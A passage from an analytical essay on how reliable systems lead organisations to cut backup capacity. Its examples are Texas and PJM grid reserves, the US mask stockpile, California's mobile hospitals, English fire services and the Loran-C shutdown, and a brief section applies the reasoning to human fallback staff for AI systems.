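The extra backup is cheap. Newell and colleagues estimated that raising the reserve margin from 10.2% to 14.1% would add about $100 million a year to the cost of a system that already cost more than $35 billion. The extra backup also makes very bad years less expensive. Carden and Dombrowsky found that one year in ten would cost at least $2.2 billion more than average at a 7% margin, compared with $1.2 billion at 11%. A society that wants to avoid such years could reasonably pay for the traditional standard, even though a lower margin would cost less on average.

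Plant reliability directly affects these results. When Carden and Dombrowsky reran their model with the lower breakdown rates from a 2018 study, the lowest-cost margin fell from 11% to 10%. Plant reliability also explains part of an apparent increase in caution. Between the 2018 and 2021 studies, the margin that the market would support rose from 10.25% to 12.25%, yet the expected number of shortages stayed at one every two years. Texas needed a higher margin to maintain the same reliability because plants were failing more often and new accounting rules overstated the contribution of wind farms.

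### A hundred independent plants

An invented example shows how this kind of rule can go wrong. Suppose a grid has 100 plants of equal capacity, and each is out 5% of the time, independently of the others. On average five are out, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. To cover the average plus three standard deviations, a planner needs about 11.5 spare plants, so the grid can serve a peak demand equal to the output of 88.5 plants.

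If better maintenance halves the outage rate, the average number of plants out falls to 2.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.6, so the formula requires only 7.2 spare plants. Demand can then grow to 92.8 plants' worth before the planner has to build anything. If demand grows that much and a cold spell disables 20 plants at once, the remaining 80 can't meet it.

| | Plants out 5% of the time | Plants out 2.5% of the time |
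|---|---|---|
| Spare plants | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Reserve margin | 13% | 7.7% |
| Chance that independent breakdowns exceed the spares | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Shortfall when the cold disables 20 plants | 8.5 | 12.8 |

The better plants have not made customers any safer from ordinary breakdowns, because the planner used the whole improvement to save money. In the cold spell, when plants fail together, customers lose 50% more power than they would have with the old plants.

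By the break-even rule, this need not be a mistake if such cold spells are rare enough. The result also depends on the assumption that maintenance does not make the plants more resistant to cold. If it also halved their vulnerability to cold, only ten plants would fail and the shortfall would be 2.8, well below the original 8.5.

The planner's main error is to assume that plants fail independently. If the outages of every pair of plants have correlation ρ, the variance of the total number of outages is 1 + 99ρ times what it would be under independence. A correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in the records of any two plants, raises the requirement at the 5% outage rate from 11.5 spare plants to about 21. Even 21 may be too few, because three standard deviations is a poor guide to the extremes when plants fail together. A planner who knows each plant's outage rate exactly could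 still badly misjudge how many spares the grid needs.

### Texas in February 2021

In a study dated 15 January 2021, Carden and Dombrowsky noted that their analysis, like similar studies, concentrated on having enough capacity for the summer peak. It therefore left out "common mode failures related to winter weather extremes" and problems in delivering gas to power plants, both of which happened exactly one month later.

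In a separate winter assessment, ERCOT (2020) expected 82,513 MW of capacity against a normal peak of 57,699 MW, a margin of 43%. In its worst scenario, very high demand coincided with 13,953 MW of outages at coal, gas and nuclear plants, and the grid still had 1,352 MW to spare. ERCOT considered unusually low wind only in a scenario with normal demand. Adding low wind to the worst scenario would have produced a shortage of about 3,900 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid standards, also judged installed capacity adequate for that winter, though it highlighted a heightened risk from extreme weather in Texas.

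The actual shortage was far larger. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, a joint inquiry by NERC and federal regulators, reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. ERCOT's operators ordered blackouts that reached 20,000 MW. At one point they had nine minutes to stop a further 17,000 MW of plants from disconnecting, which could have brought down the whole grid. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

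The cold shut down power plants both directly and by disrupting their fuel supply. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021), from the federal energy regulator, attributes 44.2% of the outages across Texas and neighbouring regions to freezing and 31.4% to fuel problems, mostly with gas. Gas wells froze, and Texas gas production fell 70% below its January average. Some of the blackouts then cut power to gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply further. NERC could not establish how much this feedback added to the shortage, but 60% of the gas plants with fuel problems had them before the blackouts began.

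A higher reserve margin would have helped only a little. Under Carden and Dombrowsky's demand forecast, the gap between the cheapest margin and the traditional standard is about 3,800 MW. That is less than a fifth of the blackouts at their worst, and many of the extra plants would presumably have frozen too. FERC found that protecting four types of component from ice and cold could have cut outages in ERCOT's area by 67%. Backup from outside the cold area also worked. The grid operators to the north and east of Texas brought in almost 13,000 MW from regions with milder weather, and their blackouts came to 3,418 MW. ERCOT's links to other grids can carry little more than 1,000 MW.

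The event's size also put it far outside the model. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whose work NERC cites, estimated an average loss of 14,000 MW for 70.5 hours, or about 987,000 MWh. That is about 220 times the typical shortage of 4,507 MWh in Carden and Dombrowsky's simulations at the reserve margin they expected the market to support.

At $9,000 per MWh, one spare megawatt that kept running through those 70.5 hours would have been worth about $630,000, or nearly seven years of its cost. By that measure, a Texan planner should have paid for more cold-resistant capacity if such a storm came more often than once in seven years. But $9,000 may be much too low a value for power during three days without heat. The Dallas analysts also estimated direct and indirect losses of $80–130 billion, or more than $80,000 per MWh. If an extra megawatt would have prevented harm at that average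 rate, it would have been worth its cost even if such a storm came only once in 60 years.

The Texas blackouts were the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had endangered the region's grid, and the 2011 episode had also forced blackouts, so the record does not fit well with the idea that reliability bred complacency. More than 40% of the plant owners whom NERC asked in the two areas where freezing was the main problem said they had not adopted specific recommendations made after 2011. The expectation that failures would be rare did play some part. When NERC consulted on a cold-weather standard after 2011, one respondent argued that "it may be another 30 years before a winter event of this magnitude", but the next one came after ten. Owners also worried about who would pay, and a plant owner bears only a small part of the harm from a blackout.

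Planners sized the next winter's backup for a smaller failure than the one they had just seen. According to ABC13, ERCOT's worst case for that winter was 10,000 to 19,000 MW of outages, compared with 34,000 MW in February, because ERCOT was counting on plants to be better prepared.

### PJM before and after Winter Storm Elliott

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, is a cleaner test because it recalculates its required reserve margin every year. The margin fell as plants improved. RTO Insider's *PJM PC/TEAC Briefs* (2017) attributes a cut that year largely to a drop in the forced outage rate, the share of time that plants are unexpectedly out of action when the grid needs them. PJM's *Market Forces Driving Increased Efficiencies and Lower Costs to Customers* describes another cut in 2019, from 15.7% to 14.8%. The main reason was an updated model of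 its plants, in which the expected forced outage rate fell to 6.12%.

During Winter Storm Elliott, over Christmas 2022, PJM's forced outage rate reached 24%, according to *An Analysis of PJM's Winter Storm Elliott Report* (2023) by NGSA, a gas industry association. If 100 plants failed independently at an average rate of 6.12%, 24 would practically never be out at once, since that is more than seven standard deviations above the average. PJM had already lost 22% of its capacity in the cold of January 2014, and it made both cuts between the two storms.

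The American Public Power Association reports that PJM still avoided interruptions and at times helped its neighbours, although it had to use emergency procedures and ask the public to save electricity. The 2019 cut of 0.9 percentage points of margin was also small compared with the storm's outages, which peaked at about 46,000 MW. If that was 24% of the fleet, the cut was worth less than 1,800 MW. PJM's formula reduced backup as reliability improved, as the argument predicts, but the reduction was too small to have determined the outcome at Christmas.

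The margin went back up after Elliott, when the next study recommended more reserves for 2027/28, according to RTO Insider's *PJM PC/TEAC Briefs* (2023). That study also used a new demand forecast, so the storm may not explain the whole increase. RTO Insider's *December 2022 Winter Storm* explicitly attributes PJM's high weekly winter reserve targets to the inclusion of Elliott in the data.

PJM's method for winter is also better than the 100-plant rule. For most of the year, PJM (2023) built its model from recent plant records. For the week of the winter peak, it used the fleet's total outages in each winter since 2007/08. These totals capture plants failing together, whatever the cause. But 16 winters contain very few severe storms, so a single new one can change the result noticeably.

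Besides buying extra capacity, PJM changed its operations, markets and planning, and its *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) tracks 30 of these changes. In a cold spell in January 2024, forced outages peaked at 16,119 MW, according to PA Environment Daily (2024). That was lower than during Elliott, partly because fewer gas wells froze. The two storms were not equally severe, so the improvement cannot all be credited to preparation.

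### Could preventing small blackouts cause large ones?

Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues raised a more general worry in the early 2000s, using a computer model of a transmission network. On each simulated day, demand grows slightly and a few lines may fail at random. Power then takes other routes, which can overload more lines and make them fail. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved. Growing demand brings the network closer to its limits until these upgrades restore some margin, and over time the network settles into a state where most blackouts are small but a few are very large.

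Suppose operators become good at stopping small blackouts. Engineers then have fewer reasons to upgrade lines, so the network runs closer to its limits, and in some versions of the model large blackouts become more common. This is a precise form of the premise that organisations size their backup to the failures they have seen. It goes further than the 100-plant example, where the planner's decisions don't affect how often the cold spell comes.

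The model has important limits and is best treated as showing that the effect is possible. Its engineers mostly react to blackouts, whereas real planners also build ahead of demand and have to meet standards. It simplifies the physics of the grid and deals with overloaded lines rather than a lack of generation. The effect also depends on how operators prevent small blackouts. Adding line capacity, for example, can reduce both small and large blackouts, at least until demand catches up. The Texas crisis does not confirm the model, since it began with frozen plants and a gas shortage.

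### Why margins are tightening now

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) finds that 13 of 23 areas in North America face problems securing enough supply over the next ten years. Data centres and other large users are driving demand forecasts up steeply, and new plants and power lines are not keeping up. Owners also plan to retire more fossil-fuel plants, many of which keep fuel on site. Most of the replacements are solar farms and batteries, which increases concern about winter shortages.

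Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) think NERC's assessment is too gloomy. In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, written for the consultancy Grid Strategies, they argue that NERC leaves out some plants that are likely to connect, undervalues imports from other regions and relies on forecasts that can overstate demand from large users. But they agree that slow grid connections and too little investment in lines between regions are creating real risks.

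Reserve margins are tightening mainly because demand is growing faster than supply, and neither side blames planners for becoming complacent after years of reliable electricity. Today's shrinking margins are therefore poor evidence that reliability leads societies to dismantle fallback capacity. PJM's cuts in 2017 and 2019 are better evidence, but they were modest.

### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Imagine a company that runs 100 AI systems and keeps a pool of staff to take over whichever ones are down. If it follows the 100-plant rule, it will shrink the pool as the systems improve, and in ordinary weeks the smaller pool will cope just as well. But if many of the systems depend on the same supplier, one fault there could take them all down at once, as the cold spell did with the power plants, and the pool would be too small because it was sized for independent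 failures. As in Texas, the backup could also fail from the same cause, since extra staff who need that supplier's software to do their work would be unable to take over.

The institutions around the formula are much harder to carry over to AI. Grid planners have outage records for individual plants, and most must meet a binding standard, so a bad winter can force the required margin back up. Electricity systems also routinely pay for standby capacity, which is a possible model for AI policy. Most organisations that use AI have no comparable outage records and no rule setting how many people they must keep. They could make the same cut as PJM without having to do the calculation that led PJM to reverse it.

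## Stockpiles, hospital beds and fire crews in quiet years

Few services have a reliability formula like the one that sets electricity reserves. Governments mostly decide year by year how many masks, hospital beds and fire engines to pay for, and this backup competes for money with services people use every day. After several quiet years, its defenders have little recent evidence that it is needed.

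### Masks in the American stockpile

The US federal government has kept a Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and medical supplies since 1999. It was originally meant for chemical and biological attacks, but Congress later expanded its purpose to cover any public health emergency. The 2009 influenza pandemic led to what was then the largest release in its history. ProPublica reports that the release included more than 85 million N95 masks, which fit closely and filter out airborne particles. The figures in CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* add up to about 98 million.

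The government never fully replaced them. For 2012 the Obama administration requested $655 million for the stockpile, about 10% more than before, partly to restock after the pandemic. A new Republican majority in the House wanted to cut federal spending, and Congress settled on $534 million. The next year the administration requested only $486 million, citing the state of the public finances. ProPublica calculates that the stockpile would have received $321 million more by the end of Obama's presidency if Congress had kept funding it at the 2010 level.

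Lack of money is only part of the explanation. If a mask cost about a dollar in a normal year, replacing all 85 million would have taken about a quarter of the missing $321 million. According to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020), officials with about $600 million a year to spend put lifesaving drugs first. This was sensible because some of these drugs come from small companies that have almost no other customer and might stop making them if the government stopped buying, while masks were normally easy to buy.

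GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks* (2022), an audit for Congress, reports that the health department (HHS) made no purchases above $1 million of protective equipment for the stockpile from 2015 to 2019. Between 2015 and 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion from non-pandemic budgets to drugs and supplies, about three-quarters of it for anthrax and smallpox. Much of the money replaced expiring stock, since one anthrax vaccine lasts four years and a smallpox pill lasts seven.

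Spending on smallpox fits poorly with the premise that organisations size their backup to the failures they have seen. Nobody has caught smallpox naturally since the 1970s, yet the government spent far more on preparing for it than on masks, which it had recently needed by the tens of millions. Backup against a very rare event can evidently survive if it has committed defenders. In this case, the defenders probably included security officials worried about an attack and the manufacturer of four anthrax and smallpox products on which HHS spent $1.7 billion.

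In December 2019 the stockpile held 12.6 million N95 masks. Two months later the health secretary, Alex Azar, told senators that the country would need at least 300 million. Snopes' *Was Obama Responsible for N95 Masks Shortage?* cites a 2015 estimate by government scientists that a severe influenza outbreak would require at least 1.7 billion, more than the stockpile had held before the 2009 pandemic. If HHS had replaced all 85 million masks, it would have started 2020 with about 98 million, about a third of Azar's figure and less than 6% of the scientists'. Failing to restock made the shortage worse, but the larger problem was that nobody had ever paid for a stock big enough for a nationwide pandemic.

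The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023) found that staff distributed their limited supplies properly but could not meet demand. It attributes the shortfall partly to foreign supply chains and just-in-time inventories. Officials had given masks low priority because hospitals could normally buy them, but in 2020 hospitals worldwide needed them at once. London Ambulance Service had the same problem when it asked neighbouring services for help on New Year's Eve, when they were busy too.

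### The stockpile since the pandemic

Congress then paid for a much larger reserve. By February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95 masks, about twice its goal, and 158,000 ventilators, up from 19,000. Ventilators need regular servicing even when unused. GAO reports that officials expected to pay about $111 million a year to store, maintain and deploy them, or 13% of the stockpile's regular budget that year. The stockpile also had no legal authority to sell masks to hospitals before they expired and use the money to buy new ones.

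Some of the restocking continued after the emergency. Healthcare Purchasing News' *ASPR Awards $367 Million to Companies to Replenish PPE National Stockpile* (2024) reports that the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs the stockpile, awarded new contracts for protective equipment, mainly isolation gowns. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) gives a budget of $1 billion for 2026 and an inventory worth $11.9 billion. Overall funding has therefore held up so far.

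The cuts have fallen on general-purpose supplies. In 2025 ASPR closed two warehouses for protective equipment and one for ultra-cold products, which freed almost $38 million that year for other projects. It also retired its "push packages", containers of mixed supplies that it could send out before anyone knew what had caused an emergency, and its Federal Medical Stations, kits for setting up temporary wards. The Strategic National Stockpile's *SNS Federal Medical Station (FMS) Deployment and Custody Transfer* offers the states 59 of these stations, with a total of 10,750 beds. They come "as is", without medicines, so that money can go towards preparing for chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

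This loss is hard to see in ASPR's performance figures. ASPR reported 29,354 people trained in 2025, against a target of 1,500, but 25,626 of that total were views of YouTube videos about the Federal Medical Stations, which it was retiring. Only 175 people attended a course in person.

States are now supposed to hold more of the everyday supplies. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) describes state and local stockpiles as the first source of commercially available products, and acknowledges that these stockpiles have no dedicated federal funding. The administration has also proposed ending the Hospital Preparedness Program. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports an official estimate that the national stockpile needs $2.1 billion in 2027, about twice what the president requested. Agencies have an incentive to estimate their needs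 high, but even a much lower figure would leave a gap for the states to fill.

### California's mobile hospitals

California has tried keeping its own large medical reserve. In 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, citing the threat of avian flu, announced a major investment in emergency medicine. A Los Angeles Times investigation, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020), describes three 200-bed hospitals that trucks could deliver within 72 hours. The reserve also included 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds. Good Morning America puts the total cost at $200 million.

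California's mobile hospitals cost $18.3 million, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*, and less than $2 million a year to keep ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011). When the recession left the state with a $26 billion deficit, the budget published by the State of California (2011) removed $1.7 million for storing and maintaining them. HealthLeaders' *CA may auction off field hospital gear* (2011) describes a wider proposal to save the $5.8 million a year that the state spent looking after $166 million of beds and equipment. The annual saving would have been about 0.02% of the deficit.

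California had suffered no catastrophe that required the hospitals since buying them, and legislators from both parties agreed to cut the $1.7 million for maintaining the hospitals. The state kept them, but their instruments needed recalibrating and their medicines went out of date. The California Legislature's *AB 355* (2013) would have restored the money. A few years later, the California Legislature's *CA AB1827* sought $2 million and warned that without funding the hospitals could not reach patients in the first phase of a disaster.

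The break-even rule suggests that this cut was a mistake. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, spending $1.7 million a year is worthwhile if the hospitals save on average one life every six years, or 17 lives in an earthquake that comes once a century. That threshold seems low for California. The Los Angeles Times' *State purchases 3 mobile hospitals* reports that after the 1994 Northridge earthquake some injured people drove to their local hospital, found it badly damaged and had to go elsewhere.

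The pandemic was a less favourable test. California opened emergency treatment sites in 2020, but few patients used them. One site, in a Sacramento sports arena, cost $4.8 million and treated nine people, CBS News reports. Even in the much worse winter that followed, ordinary hospitals put patients in tents and cafeterias and expanded further than planners had expected, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat (2021). Three more temporary hospitals would probably have added little. The lost masks and ventilators might have mattered more, because hospitals were rationing N95 masks, the Center for Public Integrity reports.

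### Hospitals without slack

Most medical surge capacity consists of empty beds in ordinary hospitals and enough staff to care for extra patients. In England the number of National Health Service (NHS) beds fell from about 299,000 in 1987/88 to about 141,000 in 2019/20, according to *NHS Hospital Bed Numbers* by the King's Fund, a health policy charity. Much of that fall reflects better care. Patients go home sooner, surgeons do many operations without an overnight stay, and the NHS has moved most long-term mental health care out of hospitals.

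Occupancy is therefore a better measure of spare capacity than the number of beds. By 2019/20, patients filled about 90% of general and acute beds in England on average, and often more than 95% in winter. American hospitals have more spare capacity, but it is shrinking. *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage* (Leuchter et al., 2025) found that average occupancy rose from 64% in the decade before the pandemic to 75% afterwards. The number of patients had barely changed, but hospitals had 16% fewer staffed beds.

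A small rise in occupancy can greatly increase a hospital's risk of running out of beds. If patients arrive independently of one another at a hypothetical hospital with 200 beds, the standard deviation of the number needing a bed is roughly the square root of the average number.

| Average number of patients | Average demand as a share of beds | Chance of too few beds on a given day | Patients without a bed if demand rises 15% |
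|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80% | About 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 180 | 90% | About 1 in 15 | 7 |
| 190 | 95% | More than 1 in 5 | 18 or 19 |

Raising bed occupancy from 80% to 95% lets a hospital treat 19% more patients with the same beds, which looks like a great success in ordinary accounts. It also makes a shortage roughly 200 times as likely on any given day. Bagust, Place and Posnett (1999) reached a similar conclusion by simulating an English hospital in *Dynamics of Bed Use in Accommodating Emergency Admissions*. The risk became noticeable above about 85% occupancy, and at 90% or more the hospital could expect regular shortages. A larger hospital can safely run somewhat fuller because random variations partly cancel out, but this doesn't help in an epidemic, when demand rises everywhere.

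*"Going Solid"* (2005), by Richard Cook and Jens Rasmussen, describes what happens when a system loses its slack. The title is power-plant slang for a pressurised vessel filling completely with water. Normally, some steam above the water cushions changes in pressure. Without it, a small change in one part of the system immediately affects the rest. Similarly, in a full hospital, a surgeon may be unable to start an operation because the patient will need an intensive care bed afterwards. That bed becomes free only when its occupant moves to a ward, which depends on someone there going home, so a late discharge can delay surgery.

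Cook and Rasmussen explain the drift towards this state with three limits: financial failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers press for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort to avoid an unacceptable workload. Both pressures move the hospital closer to accidents. Nobody knows exactly how far it can go before accidents happen, so each uneventful month at high occupancy makes it seem safe to go a little further. They don't estimate how often this happens, but their model applies to any shared pool of staff, including the remote workers who help stranded robotaxis and fell behind during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

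Hospitals also have surge capacity that occupancy figures don't show, because they can postpone planned operations and use the beds and staff for emergencies. This worked during the pandemic in 2020, but the postponed patients had to wait, and CBS News reports that Californian hospitals lost billions of dollars. A hospital that treated only emergencies would not have this option.

### Fire crews after fires became rarer

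English fire services are the closest match to the situation that better AI might create, because the danger they were built for actually declined. They attended about 470,000 fires in 2003/04 and about 150,000 in 2012/13. Smoke alarms, safer furniture, less smoking and the services' own home safety visits all contributed.

*Facing the Future* (2013), a review of fire service costs by the former government fire adviser Ken Knight, found that total incidents had fallen by 40% in a decade while spending and the number of firefighters had stayed about the same. Some services spent almost twice as much per resident as others, with little sign of better results. Knight estimated that bringing the more expensive services down to the average would save £196 million a year, and he recommended using more part-time, on-call firefighters.

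This was a reasonable case, but the number of incidents is an imperfect guide to how many crews a city needs, because a crew must be close enough to reach a fire in minutes. If fires fall by 40% but the area stays the same size, closing 40% of the stations would make journeys much longer. As with the dispatch staff in the earlier worked example, much of the cost comes from being ready at all, so fires can become much rarer before it makes sense to close a station.

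The services then shrank. The number of firefighters in England fell by roughly a sixth during the 2010s. In January 2014 London closed ten fire stations and removed 14 fire engines, and it later removed another 13, leaving 142.

On 19 July 2022 the temperature in England passed 40°C for the first time on record. London Fire Brigade took more than 2,600 calls, compared with about 350 on a normal day, and had its busiest day since the Second World War. Grass fires spread to buildings and destroyed about 40 properties. The Fire Brigades Union blamed years of cuts.

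The 27 missing engines would have made the fleet 19% larger on a day when calls were seven times their normal level. Many callers were presumably reporting the same fires, so the real workload rose by less, but no plausible budget would have paid for enough engines to handle it. The extra engines might still have saved some homes by arriving earlier. The larger mistake would be to treat the decline in house fires as evidence about grass fires in extreme heat, because the record of that decline, though accurate, came from different conditions.

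On ordinary days, the cuts seem to have done little visible harm. Fire engines now take longer to arrive on average, yet annual fire deaths in England have not risen in any sustained way since Knight's review. The worst year of the following decade included the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, where the deaths were mainly due to combustible cladding and mistakes in the response. Deaths might have fallen further without the cuts, but someone judging the cuts by expected harm could reasonably defend them.

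### How memories of a disaster fade

Flood insurance provides some of the best evidence on how long people stay prepared. The economist Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that take-up in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a large flood, then declined until the effect disappeared after about nine years. Take-up also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one.

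A flood usually changes the local risk very little, so homeowners who knew the full record would have little reason to buy insurance afterwards and even less to drop it later. Gallagher found that the pattern fitted people who learn from recent floods but forget older ones or never knew about them. New residents, for example, may not know that their street flooded twelve years ago. The effect was also limited, since a 9% rise means that most households did not change their behaviour.

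If organisations forget past failures, making failures rarer can increase how often they happen without a backup. Suppose an organisation keeps a backup for exactly nine years after each failure and then drops it. By the earlier formula for clean records, the chance of nine years without a failure is e^(−9λ), so failures without a backup occur at a rate of λe^(−9λ) a year.

| Failure rate | Share of failures that find a backup in place | Failures without a backup |
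|---|---|---|
| One in 2 years | 99% | One in 180 years |
| One in 5 years | 83% | One in 30 years |
| One in 9 years | 63% | One in 24 years |
| One in 30 years | 26% | One in 40 years |
| One in 100 years | 9% | One in 109 years |

When failures are frequent, each one prompts the organisation to renew its backup before the next. As the system improves, unprotected failures at first become more common, because more of the gaps between failures outlast the organisation's memory. They peak when the average gap equals the nine years for which the organisation remembers a failure, then become rarer as the system improves further. If unprotected failures cause almost all the harm, total expected harm can therefore rise for part of the time that the system is improving. Real organisations don't forget on a fixed date, and the result would disappear if a law kept the backup in place.

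Politicians have electoral reasons to let preparation lapse. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with county votes in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. That estimate comes from comparing places and years, not from an experiment, and counties that spend more on preparedness may differ in other ways. But even if the benefit were much smaller, politicians would still be underspending.

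California's budgets fit this pattern. The state saved $1.7 million in 2011 by no longer maintaining its mobile hospitals. KQED's *California Learns Costly Pandemic Lesson About Hospitals* reports that ten years later the state set aside $74.5 million to pay late bills for emergency beds and staff and to prepare for another surge.

Successful preparation can also remove the evidence that it was needed, which people often call the preparedness paradox. The usual example is the year 2000 computer bug. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which gave that view some support, but they may have depended less on old software or benefited from repairs made elsewhere. A quiet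 year can follow either good preparation or a threat that was never serious, so it doesn't by itself show whether the preparation was needed.

### How protection can attract more people into danger

Reliable protection can also increase the number of people who need it. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White argued that flood defences encourage building on land that can still flood. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

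Suppose 100 houses stand on a plain that floods once every ten years, so an average of ten houses flood each year. A levee then reduces floods to one every 100 years. If nobody builds more houses, the average falls to one a year. If the levee's protection attracts new building and the plain grows to 500 houses, each flood hits five times as many houses, but the average is still only five a year. The average exceeds the original ten only if there are more than 1,000 houses.

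The levee effect therefore always makes a failure worse, but whether it increases total harm depends on how fast people move in. A full accounting would also include what people gain from living behind the levee. Unlike cuts to stockpiles and fire crews, the effect doesn't require anyone to remove a backup. A city could keep the same number of manual dispatchers for decades and still become more vulnerable if its population grew, or if its hospitals closed their own emergency telephone lines because central dispatch had become so dependable.

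### Finland kept its stocks and Sweden sold them

Finland and Sweden built up large emergency stocks during the Cold War, and Finland kept its stocks. Its National Emergency Supply Agency holds reserves of fuel, grain and medical supplies, and much of the money comes from a small levy on energy. In March 2020 the agency released protective masks to hospitals while other governments were searching for them abroad.

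Sweden decided in the 1990s that an invasion was now very unlikely. Over the following years it sold or scrapped most of its emergency food, fuel and medical stocks, including its field hospitals. It resumed planning for war in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea, and has since begun to rebuild. It plans to set up new grain reserves in the north first. It has similarly reversed course on cash.

The levy probably helped Finland, because the reserves did not have to compete with schools and hospitals in every annual budget. But Finland also has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had fought two wars against the Soviet Union, so its leaders had more reason than Sweden's to think the danger remained. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of funding. Keeping an agency also did not guarantee good decisions. The Finnish agency's chief executive resigned in April 2020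 after it paid for Chinese masks that turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals.

Sweden's decision to sell its reserves is easier to criticise now than it was in 1995. For about 20 years, the country avoided the cost of replacing food and medicines, and it had no war in that time. The sale was worthwhile if those savings were larger than the cost of rebuilding plus the harm from shortages in 2020. It becomes a mistake if a threat returns before Sweden can restore its reserves, which was the main risk in selling.

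### Falling risk or tight budgets

If reliability leads societies to dismantle fallback capacity, we would expect them to cut it because the danger seems to have fallen. Sweden is the closest match among the three cases. Most of the American and Californian cuts had a different cause. Congress reduced the stockpile's budget soon after a pandemic had used up part of the stock, and California was short of money for almost everything. A quiet period may have made both reserves easier to reduce, but a budget crisis prompted the cuts.

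English fire services faced a falling risk of fire and a shrinking public budget at the same time. One way to separate the two effects is to compare fire services with services whose workload had not fallen. The National Audit Office's *Financial Sustainability of Fire and Rescue Services* (2015) found that central government funding fell by 28% in real terms between 2010/11 and 2015/16 for stand-alone fire authorities, and by 37% for local councils as a whole. Fire services therefore lost a smaller share than councils, even though fires had fallen by two-thirds. Austerity explains the timing and most of the size of the cuts, and the fall in fires mainly gave ministers a good argument for them.

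This weakens the case that reliability alone causes dismantling, but the backup for reliable services is still at risk. Governments face tight budgets every decade or so. After many quiet years, a service may keep its backup until the next tight budget and then lose it quickly, as happened with California's mobile hospitals.

Most of these cases are also well known because they ended badly. Reporters looked into California's missing masks in 2020 because hospitals were short of them. Few people investigate a depot that closed and was never needed, so a list of famous failures makes cutting backup capacity look more dangerous than it is. A fairer test would take every cut of a certain kind and count how many led to harm. The cuts to English fire services come close to such a test because they were widespread, and fire deaths did not rise in any sustained way.

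Ending routine smallpox vaccination is an example of a cut that went well. The United States stopped routinely vaccinating children in 1972, when the vaccine was killing several Americans a year and the disease had been absent from the country for more than two decades. No outbreak has followed. The government kept a reserve of vaccine in case the virus returned, and that reserve is now one of the national stockpile's largest expenses.

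## Navigation, cash and aircraft crews after a reliable replacement arrives

Stockpiles and fire crews guard against dangers that may fade. AI more often takes over a job that people or older machines already do, so the old method loses its everyday users as well as its budget. Satellite navigation, card payments and automated cockpits replaced older methods in the same way.

### The shutdown of Loran-C

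Loran-C was a radio navigation system that the US government set up in 1957. A receiver on a ship or aircraft measured differences in the arrival times of pulses from several ground stations and used them to calculate its position. GPS satellites later gave more accurate positions worldwide, and by 2009 few people still used Loran. But GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Loran used much stronger signals at a different frequency, so something that disabled GPS would probably leave Loran working.

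*Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran* (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009) sets out a unanimous recommendation from 2006 to finish eLoran, a modernised version of Loran, and run it for 20 years as the national backup. Bradford Parkinson, who chaired the team, had been the first chief architect of GPS. The Department of Homeland Security announced on 8 February 2008 that it would follow this advice. According to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009), the department cut the funding a year later while still assessing whether GPS needed a backup. The Coast Guard, which is part of the department, began switching off the 24 Loran stations on 8 February 2010.

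The Office of Management and Budget's *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* (2009) estimates that ending Loran-C would save $190 million over five years. It describes the system as obsolete and unable to back up GPS in its current state. Parkinson and colleagues were defending the upgraded version, eLoran, which was about 70% complete. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) argues that the savings estimate ignores the cost of closing the stations. Parkinson and colleagues put that cost at $146 million, slightly more than the $143 million needed to finish eLoran, and therefore described eLoran as free. However, the government would still have paid about $20 million a year to run it and $15 million a year for overdue repairs.

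The break-even rule gives a rough idea of whether $35 million a year was worth paying. Economists at RTI International estimated in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. If eLoran would have prevented half of that loss, it was worth keeping as long as the whole country could expect to lose GPS for a day more than once every 14 years. No such outage has happened in almost 17 years, which gives the shutdown some support, but by the rule of three it would take about 43 years without one to rule out the break-even rate. One week-long outage per century would also have justified the cost.

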